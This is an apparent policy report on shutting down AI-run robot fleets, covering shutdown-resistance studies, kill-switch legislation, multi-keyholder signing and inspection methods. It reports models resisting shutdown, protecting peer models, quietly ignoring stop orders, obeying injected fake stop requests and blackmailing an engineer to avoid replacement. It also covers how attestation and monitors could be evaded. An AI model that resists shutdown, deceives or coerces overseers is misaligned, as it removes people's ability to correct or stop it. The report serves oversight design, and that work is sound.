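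In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models protected another model at rates of up to 99%, although the researchers had only told them about past interactions with it. DIGIT lists the seven models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 4.7. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that mentioning another AI made some models protect themselves more. GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

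All of these situations were artificial, and they do not show that warehouse robots would defend each other. They are still a good reason not to put one AI in charge of shutting down another. A fleet operator might let a supervising AI pass on stop orders because it already manages the robots' work. If that AI refused to pass on even one order, to protect the robots, thousands of them could keep running.

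### When the AI can check the order

A model that ignores a stop request may be resisting, or it may suspect that the request is fake. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these cases by giving models a tool to check whether a request carried their trusted operator's signature. The study inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven recent models to continue from there. The recordings came from two standard software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real conversations between developers and an AI.

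Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the real conversations. These rates are far lower than those in Palisade's and Knecht's experiments, probably because the models faced routine interruptions during ordinary work.

The researchers had also run both standard tests without the signature check. In a separate experiment, they hid fake stop requests in files and data that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, so the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

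| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a request, without check | Obeyed a fake request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

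When models could not check whether a stop request was genuine, those that reliably stopped tended to obey fake requests too, while those that were hard to fool often ignored genuine ones. Anthropic's Fable 5, the clearest example, obeyed only one fake request but ignored 23% of genuine ones. With the signature check, it never failed to stop on Terminal-Bench. Robots would benefit from the same kind of check, because obeying a fake stop request can do as much damage as ignoring a genuine one.

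Signatures did not prevent every failure. In the real conversations, 60.8% of failures happened after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 once checked a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Some models treated a warning about their dwindling budget as a reason to hurry, even though the warning was an instruction to stop.

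In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses contained neither a refusal nor a request for more time, and the models just kept working. Keyholders therefore could not rely on a robot to report that it was resisting, and would have to measure whether its motors had stopped.

These results describe how models behave when little is at stake and they have no plan to outwit anyone. The same tests would not reveal an AI that hid its intentions until it could win, because it would stop when told to in every test.

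### A stop that bypasses the AI

None of these experiments can establish how a future AI would behave, so a shutdown should not depend on the AI's consent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model's resistance has no effect until the surrounding program carries out the model's output. The model's permissions therefore matter as much as what it tries to do. The robot dog could interfere because the program let the model change the shutdown software. If the red button had cut the motor torque through a separate safety circuit, changing that software would not have prevented the shutdown.

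The AI's cooperation is still useful. If a stop order gave robots a few seconds before a separate circuit cut the torque, most current models would probably use that time to stop safely. The AI must not be able to extend the deadline, however good its reasons sound, because a model that has nearly finished its work tends to request more time.

Even with a bypass on each robot, the AI could interfere elsewhere. It could use other robots to keep technicians away, or persuade owners to remove the circuit long before an emergency. It could also pressure the people who give the order. Anthropic tested 16 models as email agents in simulated companies, and LawAI reports that nearly all were willing to attempt blackmail or corporate espionage to avoid replacement or shutdown. News Ghana describes a related test in which Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having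 an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair in about 84% of runs.

Those scenarios left the models few other options, so the percentages are weak evidence of everyday behaviour. But a keyholder is easier to blackmail or mislead than a relay. If keyholders learn what the robots are doing only through the AI that controls them, the AI can delay the shutdown by making everything look normal. Keyholders would need cameras, inspectors or other sources that the AI cannot alter.

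## Who may order a shutdown

No law designates who may order a shutdown of the world's robots. The nearest equivalents are powers, most of them still proposals, that would let a government order a company to turn off an AI model. These powers work much better on AI that runs in the company's own data centres than on robots that carry their AI on board.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the US Department of Homeland Security order such a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

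The bill covers only large AI systems and large companies. The computing power used to develop the system must have been worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

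A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down completely. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. Falling back to an earlier version might let a hospital robot finish lowering a patient before it stopped.

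The department could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had happened outside a structured test:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

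Most of these would allow an order before anyone was hurt, but the incident must already have occurred, so a credible warning would not be enough. The exception for tests leaves another gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

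The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. The company would then have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check the company's compliance through an audit, an inspection or data from the system.

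The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. If it didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would be nearly 15 times the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company just above the revenue threshold earns from its system.

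The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously using AI, so a humanoid could qualify, but its manufacturer probably would not earn enough to be covered. If all 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 had sold for about $20,000, the price of a G1, they would have brought in $260 million, roughly half of what a single company must earn. Many models cost more, but dozens of companies share the sales. A manufacturer that sells robots outright with the AI already on board may also fall outside the wording about interfaces and hosted services. The department could close both gaps when it revises the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

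The bill is more likely to cover a large AI company that runs robots' models in its data centres, though an order to that company would not cut the power to the robots' motion controllers. If the bill did cover a company whose AI runs on board, the company would need a way to shut down the copies inside its customers' robots, such as a stop receiver or an expiring permission, but the bill does not specify one.

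Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. If a hostile AI had already taken over the company's systems, the company might receive the order but be unable to carry it out.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls misuse far more likely and warns that companies might do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since the bill sets no deadline for the company to comply. His worry about a legal minimum is less convincing for robots, because the G1 has no independent safety controller and even a minimum standard would be an improvement.

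On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January.

### Trump's opposition and the June order

President Trump has rejected new AI rules in general. In September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that the industry might need a mandatory kill switch that a third party could check. Trump dismissed the safety fears the same day, according to KBC's *Trump says AI safety fears a ‘hoax’*. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

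Before the midterm elections, Trump also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress, which they then did (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote. The podcast host Rob Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. They would therefore need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches could attract that much support, but he is more confident about tighter chip export controls, which he thinks probably have majorities in both parties.

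Trump's claim about existing power is partly right. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Infostart's Hungarian report *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) names the models as Mythos and Fable and gives their ability to carry out cyberattacks as the reason. Anthropic withdrew them for all users, in the United States and abroad, and restored them on 1 July.

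One government's order to one company made two AI models unavailable worldwide for 19 days, and no other country had a say in it. This is the best evidence so far that a global shutdown order can work without a global authority, at least if the company cooperates.

The order worked because Anthropic controlled its users' access to the models. The same kind of order could reach robots whose AI runs in an American company's data centre. If Anthropic had sold the models inside 100,000 robots, it would have had to reach each robot, and any that were offline would have kept their copies.

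### California's proposal

California has come close to requiring a kill switch before. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly and fully. It applied only to models the companies directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), so it would probably not have reached a model running in a customer's robot. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He worried that it would stifle innovation and that the smaller models it exempted could be dangerous. The second worry applies to robots, because their onboard models tend to be small.

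Newsom returned to the idea after the Hugging Face break-in. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to consider, among other ideas, a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it worked, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

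*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a California state report, recommends giving officials the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The companies would have the first chance to contain the danger, and the state would step in if they refused, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

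Under a California proposal, state officials could order the shutdown of an AI model only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency services office would investigate the incident afterwards.

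Unlike H.R. 9917, this would let officials act on a threat before an incident. With a fleet of robots, an order given only after an incident could come too late.

Companies would also have to test how a shutdown might fail. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who supports the proposal, gives examples: the model might resist or copy itself elsewhere, or outsiders might get into the shutdown controls. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the plan would also involve cloud providers, and it acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A robot that runs its own AI would be similarly hard to disable. California could order the manufacturer to send a stop command or let the robot's permission to operate expire, but this would work only if the robot had a mechanism that responded.

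None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, supports the shutdown power. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure would take effect when the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

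He expects companies to challenge the law in court, partly by arguing that California is regulating beyond its borders. That argument would be stronger against a robot shutdown than against most AI rules. California can set conditions for robots sold in the state, but a judge might not let it stop a Chinese-made robot in a Texas warehouse.

### Stop buttons in Europe and China

European law has focused on shutdown by the person at the machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The detailed rules for AI built into machinery will come later, through the Machinery Regulation.

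This kind of rule can work for a robot running its own AI, because the stop control is part of the robot and does not depend on a data centre. But it gives the power to stop a robot to whoever is supervising it, so an official in Brussels would not gain a way to stop every robot in Europe.

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics. Attached was a model licence under which designers should build in obvious "opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The resolution was not binding, and the licence did not specify who could use the switches. That omission matters much more for a fleet than for a single robot in a workshop.

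China's proposed one-click switch for a humanoid's emotional mode would be inside the robot, so it could work offline. A regulator who can require that switch could presumably also require one for the motors. Because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, such a rule would cover more of them than any American law now under discussion.

### Authority without a working switch

A legal power to stop a machine does little good if the machine has no usable stop. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined 1,213 incidents and found no usable stop in about 80% of them, or roughly 970. This figure probably overstates how often stops are missing in general, because an incident that someone stopped in time is less likely to be recorded. It should still concern legislators, because an official's order to stop would have had nothing to trigger in those 970 cases.

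Robot law therefore needs rules that make manufacturers build the receiver and connect it to the motors, and rules on who may use it. H.R. 9917 and the California proposal cover both for AI models in data centres. For robots, Europe has much of what it needs on manufacturing but almost nothing on who may order a shutdown.

### When stopping is worth it

Whoever holds the power has to decide when to use it. Stopping is warranted when

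p × H > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, H is the harm that stopping would avert if it were, and C is the harm that stopping would cause. Put another way, the keyholders should stop the robots once p is greater than C ÷ H.

Suppose a global stop costs $500 per robot in recovery and lost work, or $50 million for 100,000 robots, and would avert $5 billion of harm if the threat were real. The stop is then worth ordering if the threat has more than a 1% chance of being real, so the keyholders should give the order even if they are 98% sure that it's a false alarm. At exactly 1%, an average of 99 in every 100 stops would be false alarms, and the 100 stops would cost $5 billion and avert $5 billion of harm.

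If hospitals and warehouses came to depend on robots and a shutdown cost $2 billion, the threshold would rise to 40%. It might rise less in practice, because a hostile AI could also do more harm with robots that people depended on.

H counts only the harm that the stop would prevent. A stop that comes too late, or misses the robots that the AI is using, prevents very little. But if the threat is a hostile takeover, people may put H so high that almost any probability justifies stopping. If H is $100 trillion, the threshold in this example falls to one in two million, and a keyholder could defend a shutdown by citing a rumour. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small with any confidence, so the keyholders would need to agree beforehand on what evidence counts.

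A single alarm can be weak evidence of a takeover attempt. Suppose an attempt begins on one day in 100,000, and a monitoring system detects 99% of attempts but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. After an alarm, the probability of a real attempt is only about 0.1%, because false alarms are much more common than real attempts. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also raises the alarm, the probability rises to about 9%. If the threshold for ordering a global stop were a 1% probability of a real attempt, one alarm would not justify a stop, but two would. The second alarm adds much less evidence if both systems use the same data, and none if a hostile AI can trigger or silence both.

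Stopping fewer robots requires less evidence. If the alarm concerned one manufacturer's 5,000 robots, stopping only those would cost $2.5 million. If that prevented the same $5 billion of harm, the threshold would be 0.05%, and a single alarm would be enough to justify the stop. Keyholders could stop that fleet immediately, then investigate whether to stop the rest.

The people deciding may be biased for or against a shutdown. A manufacturer loses sales when its robots stop. An official gets blamed for a false stop, but nobody can see the disaster that a justified stop prevented. A government might be eager to stop a rival country's robots. Because these biases differ, there is good reason to divide the decision among different kinds of keyholders.

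### Sharing the keys

Under H.R. 9917, one cabinet secretary would make the decision. The secretary would have to consult two other officials, but they could not block it. A stop order for robots could instead require several signatures, each made with a key held by a different person.

Suppose there are five keyholders. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable and willing to sign when an order is justified, and a 5% chance that someone has bribed, blackmailed or hacked them. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least k of the five will sign is

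P = Σ C(5, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of five. Setting q to 0.9 gives the chance that a justified order goes out, and setting it to 0.05 gives the chance that compromised keyholders can send an unjustified one. The last column of the table assumes that all five eventually respond, each after a random delay that averages ten minutes and follows an exponential distribution.

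| Approvals required | Justified order can go out | Compromised keyholders can force a stop | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 2 minutes |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 8 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 13 minutes |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | Under 0.0001% | 23 minutes |

Three approvals look like the best compromise. Compared with a single approval, they make abuse nearly 200 times less likely and reduce availability by less than one percentage point. They also add six minutes, which is a bigger problem because a robot can hurt many people in that time. Local emergency stops and smaller shutdown orders would have to protect people in the meantime.

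Requiring all five keyholders to agree is worse than it looks in the table, because any one of them can then block a justified order. A hostile AI could keep its robots running by blackmailing only one person, and there is a 22.6% chance that at least one of the five is already compromised. If an order needs only three of the five, an attacker must control three keyholders to force a shutdown or to block one.

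All of these figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that compromises all five, such as a flaw in the signing device they all use, the chance of abuse with three required approvals rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A single event can also reduce availability. If an attacker cuts off two keyholders just before an emergency, the chance that the other three all sign, as they must, is 73%. Five officials of one government, with the same phones and the same briefings, would offer much less protection than five separate organisations in different countries, though it would be difficult to get rival states to agree on such a group.

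Expiring permissions have to be renewed automatically, with keyholders voting only on whether to end the renewals. If three of five people had to approve each hourly renewal, too few would respond about 0.9% of the time, causing a worldwide false stop roughly once every five days. The renewal servers must also be unable to keep signing after keyholders vote to end renewals, or whoever controls the servers can overrule them.

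The robots could check three separate signatures, which is simple and leaves a record of who approved the order. Alternatively, each keyholder could hold a share of one private key, and any three could together produce a single signature. The group could then replace a keyholder by issuing new shares, without changing the public key stored in every robot. But if the keyholders assembled the full key on one computer to sign, someone who had compromised that computer could copy the key and sign later orders alone. Some joint signing methods avoid this by never assembling the key, but they require more complicated software.

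The number of approvals required could also depend on how many robots the order would stop, and for how long. One keyholder might be able to halt a single fleet for an hour, while a one-day global stop would require three. Extending the global stop might require four, so that a small group could not keep the world's robots switched off indefinitely. When an order lapsed, the robots should stay still until somebody restarted them in person, because otherwise a hostile AI could just wait for the order to expire.

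## Checking that the switch exists and works

A vote by the keyholders achieves nothing if the robots' stop receivers are missing, disconnected or fake. Manufacturers can promise that every robot has a working switch, but governments that distrust them, or each other, will want inspectors to check. The inspectors would have to establish five claims:

- The robot's design includes a switch that would work.
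- Each robot that leaves the factory matches the design.
- Nobody has altered the robot since.
- Manufacturers and owners have declared all their robots.
- After a stop order, the robots really stopped.

Small failure rates add up across the five claims. If each claim were true of 99% of robots, and the failures were independent, only about 95% of robots would stop. In a fleet of 100,000, about 4,900 would keep running.

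### The landmine rule

The closest treaty rule on machines that must switch themselves off is about landmines. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), as published by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and hand-laid ones outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

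The backup, self-deactivation, is deliberately crude. The protocol defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the mine needs, such as its battery. An expiring permission works similarly, because the robot stops when the permission runs out. A robot's battery could not serve this purpose, because the robot can plug itself in.

Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can together meet a strict limit. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines, the backup has to disable 99% of the rest to leave only one in 1,000 active. With 100,000 robots and the same failure rates, the main mechanism would leave 10,000 running and the backup would reduce that to 100.

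The protocol is much weaker on checking compliance. States report and meet once a year and promise to consult each other about problems, but none has to let inspectors test its mines. States could also postpone the limits for older mines until nine years after the protocol took effect. Belarus invoked that clause in March 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. A similar delay for robots would exempt the tens of thousands of humanoids already sold, probably for the rest of their working lives.

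Mines also do not try to stay active. A failure rate measured on mines or ordinary robots reflects defects, so it is little help in predicting how often the switch would fail on a machine whose software resists it.

### Reviewing the design

A design reviewer would start with the circuit diagrams and the program on the safety chip. They would trace the line from the stop receiver to the motor drives and look for any other way to power the motors. They would also list every way to write to the safety chip's memory, because a hostile AI could use any of them to disable the switch. Both jobs are much easier if the receiver has a single output that carries only "run" or "stop".

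A manufacturer's documents can be incomplete. Unitree's Go1 robot dog, for example, had an undocumented remote-access service. Reviewers therefore need to buy robots anonymously and take them apart, as well as read the documents.

A teardown reveals less about what is inside a chip. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, gave their lowest readiness rating to checking that new AI chips contain the required control mechanisms. A robot's safety chip could be far simpler than an AI chip, which should make it easier to check, but someone would still have to develop the procedure.

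There are also many designs to review. The Chinese ministry counted more than 400 humanoid models by mid-2026. If a team of five needed a month for each, reviewing them all would take about 167 person-years. Requiring every manufacturer to use the same safety module would reduce this to one thorough review and a short check of how each model connects to the module. But a flaw in the module would then affect every robot.

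### Testing robots from the factory

A manufacturer could submit a good design and build something else, to save money or because its government told it to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI catalogue, suggests that inspectors could use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a chip factory builds in the agreed controls, has the capacity it claims and makes nothing in secret. The same methods could work at a robot factory.

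Inspectors could also check vehicles leaving robot factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The 1987 treaty let inspectors continuously monitor the gates of former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A humanoid robot fits in a car, so inspectors would have to check nearly every vehicle.

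They would also pick finished robots at random and try to stop them. If a share p of the robots have a faulty switch, the chance that n random tests all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence of finding at least one faulty robot, the inspectors need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of robots that are faulty | Faulty robots among 100,000 | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
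| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

A fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find. For large fleets, the size of the fleet hardly matters, so 2,995 tests would be enough for 100,000 robots or a million. Small manufacturers would need a much larger share of their robots tested. For a fleet of 5,000 with five faulty robots, inspectors would have to test about 2,250, nearly half of them.

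To show with 95% confidence that the switch meets the landmine standard of one failure in 1,000, inspectors would need 2,995 successful stops in a row. If one robot failed to stop, they would need about 4,740 tests in total, with no second failure, to reach the same confidence.

Testing two independent mechanisms separately would require far fewer tests. Showing that a stop order fails on fewer than 10% of robots takes 29 successful tests, and showing that an expiring permission fails on fewer than 1% takes 299. Together, these 328 tests imply that both mechanisms would fail together on fewer than one robot in 1,000, although the confidence that both limits hold drops to about 90%. This calculation is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently. If both operate the same relay, one bad batch of relays could disable both.

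### Choosing which robots to test

The arithmetic holds only if inspectors choose the robots. A company that chooses them can present 2,995 good ones and hide the rest. Even a random sample from the company's list would miss any robots that are not on it. If 1,000 modified robots are kept in an undeclared building, inspectors could test all the other 99,000 and find nothing wrong.

A recent smuggling case suggests that inspectors may also be shown fakes. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly replaced servers they had already shipped with non-working replicas that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the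 inspection.

Robot owners could do the reverse and put a modified robot's serial number on a good one. Inspectors would need to read the identity from the safety chip and make the robot walk before they stopped it. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, in which a customer has to send back a particular chip at short notice. An inspector could likewise ask for a particular robot, which would expose owners who could not produce it.

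Inspections must come at short notice. The Chip Security Act, the American bill on tracking exported AI chips, would accept "periodic" audits at a customer's site as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post by a blogger without legal training, objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. The objection is even stronger for robots, because they can leave the site without being carried.

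Video inspections would be cheaper than visits, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could use AI to fake the footage. This makes video a particularly poor choice when the suspected opponent is an AI.

Inspectors would also have to open some safety modules, because an ordinary stop test might never reveal a hidden feature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes short-notice inspections, attestation and destructive testing of hardware samples. The scale's creators consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Destroying 299 whole G1s would cost about $6 million at $20,000 each, so inspectors would probably remove and destroy only the modules.

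### Proving that nobody has altered a robot

An owner or attacker could tamper with a robot long after it passed its factory test. Inspectors cannot keep visiting 100,000 robots, but attestation would let them check the robots remotely.

When the safety chip starts, it calculates a hash of its own program, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. Inspectors send the chip a random number, and the chip returns the number and the hash, signed with a private key that never leaves the chip. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the approved program, the chip was running the right software when it calculated the hash. The random number prevents replays, as it does with expiring permissions. Computers can run this check automatically on every robot that is online, so inspectors would not have to rely on a sample.

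A hash reflects the software only at the moment the hash is calculated. *Privadome* (2022), a privacy system for delivery drones, checks a drone's software at start-up and each application when it launches. According to its security analysis, an attacker could change the software after it is checked but before it is used, a common weakness of attestation. One remedy it mentions is to attest the path a program follows as it runs, which can reveal an attack that leaves the stored program unchanged.

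Frequent checks at unpredictable times also help catch temporary changes to the program. If checks come once an hour on average, a change that lasts ten minutes has an 85% chance of being missed. If they come once a minute on average, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. The safety chip would have to start the checks itself, since a hostile AI on the main computer could delay requests from outside until it had restored the original program.

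Attestation covers only what the chip can measure, so it would miss a bypass wire or a module kept running on a shelf. It would also approve genuine software that has flaws, like the G1's. Whoever issues the chips' keys could put some on an ordinary computer and use it to impersonate a thousand robots. Governments that distrusted a manufacturer would want to supervise the issuing of keys.

### Counting the robots

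In May 2026, China launched a national register that gives each humanoid robot a 29-digit code, with two digits for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the serial number. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that companies had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots and that a robot without one is not allowed to enter the Chinese market.

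Some of the rules would suit a kill switch. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language service, anyone who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the code to the robot and retest it. If the safety module counted as a key part, any legitimate replacement would require a new stop test. The scheme also bans refurbishing and reselling scrapped robots, which makes it harder for old machines to disappear from the register and return to use.

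The scheme has gaps in coverage. It applies to robots sold or used in China, so exports could escape it. According to News Ghana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* (2026), it covers two-legged, human-shaped machines, so robot dogs and humanoids on wheels are left out. Just over 100 companies had joined by May, but Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) later put the number of Chinese humanoid manufacturers at more than 140.

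A register is convincing only if it agrees with other evidence, and the counts for the first half of 2026 already conflict. An industry report in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives a figure for China alone that is about twice the lowest estimate for the whole world. Unsold stock cannot explain the whole gap, because the report counts shipments rather than production. Inspectors who did not know which count to believe could overlook 20,000 missing robots.

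Inspectors could also use parts sales to look for undeclared robots. The G1 has 29 joint motors in its body, so 100,000 declared robots of similar design would need 2.9 million. If suppliers had sold 3 million, the extra 100,000 might be spares, or they might be inside about 3,400 undeclared robots. Inspectors could compare this estimate with sales of onboard computers, since each robot needs at least one.

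Neither check is precise. An error of 2% in the motor count could hide 2,000 robots. The motors and processors may also go into other machines, and a manufacturer that makes its own motors could leave some out of its records. Inspectors would also have to audit the motor factories and possibly the suppliers of magnets and gears.

### What carries over from AI chips

The most detailed plans for this kind of register concern AI chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

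The treaty gives governments 120 days to find all these clusters, but an appendix expects the smallest ones to take much longer:

| Size of cluster, in H100 equivalents | When it would be on the register |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 | Year 2 |
| 1 | Never |

Robots belong near the bottom of this table. The price of 16 H100s buys about 25 G1s, which would fit in a garage. If a robot treaty ignored sites with fewer than 25 robots, a hostile AI could spread 100,000 robots across about 4,200 sites without having to register any. The treaty would have to cover single robots, and MIRI gives up on trying to control chips at that level.

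Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as facilities get smaller. A warehouse of switched-off robots would be harder to find than a large data centre because it needs no special cooling and looks like any other warehouse.

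Sales records have limits too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. A robot register that listed owners would be useful, but inspectors would also need to find the robots.

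Chip production is easy to monitor because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But robots are harder to monitor because they come from well over 100 manufacturers and contain mostly ordinary parts. The chips inside them are also less closely monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and Barnett and colleagues give monitoring of consumer computers their lowest readiness rating.

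Location checks would also work less well for robots than for chips. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 km away. The Chip Security Act could require such a check, though it would also allow inspections or statements by the company. The industry has called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A robot on a mobile network might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which would prove only that it is within 6,000 km, and a robot that is switched off would not reply at all.

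Attestation can check only declared robots, so even a perfect check would miss hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the same limit for computing clusters. It proposes a way to show that a declared cluster ran no undeclared work, but detecting undeclared clusters is outside its scope.

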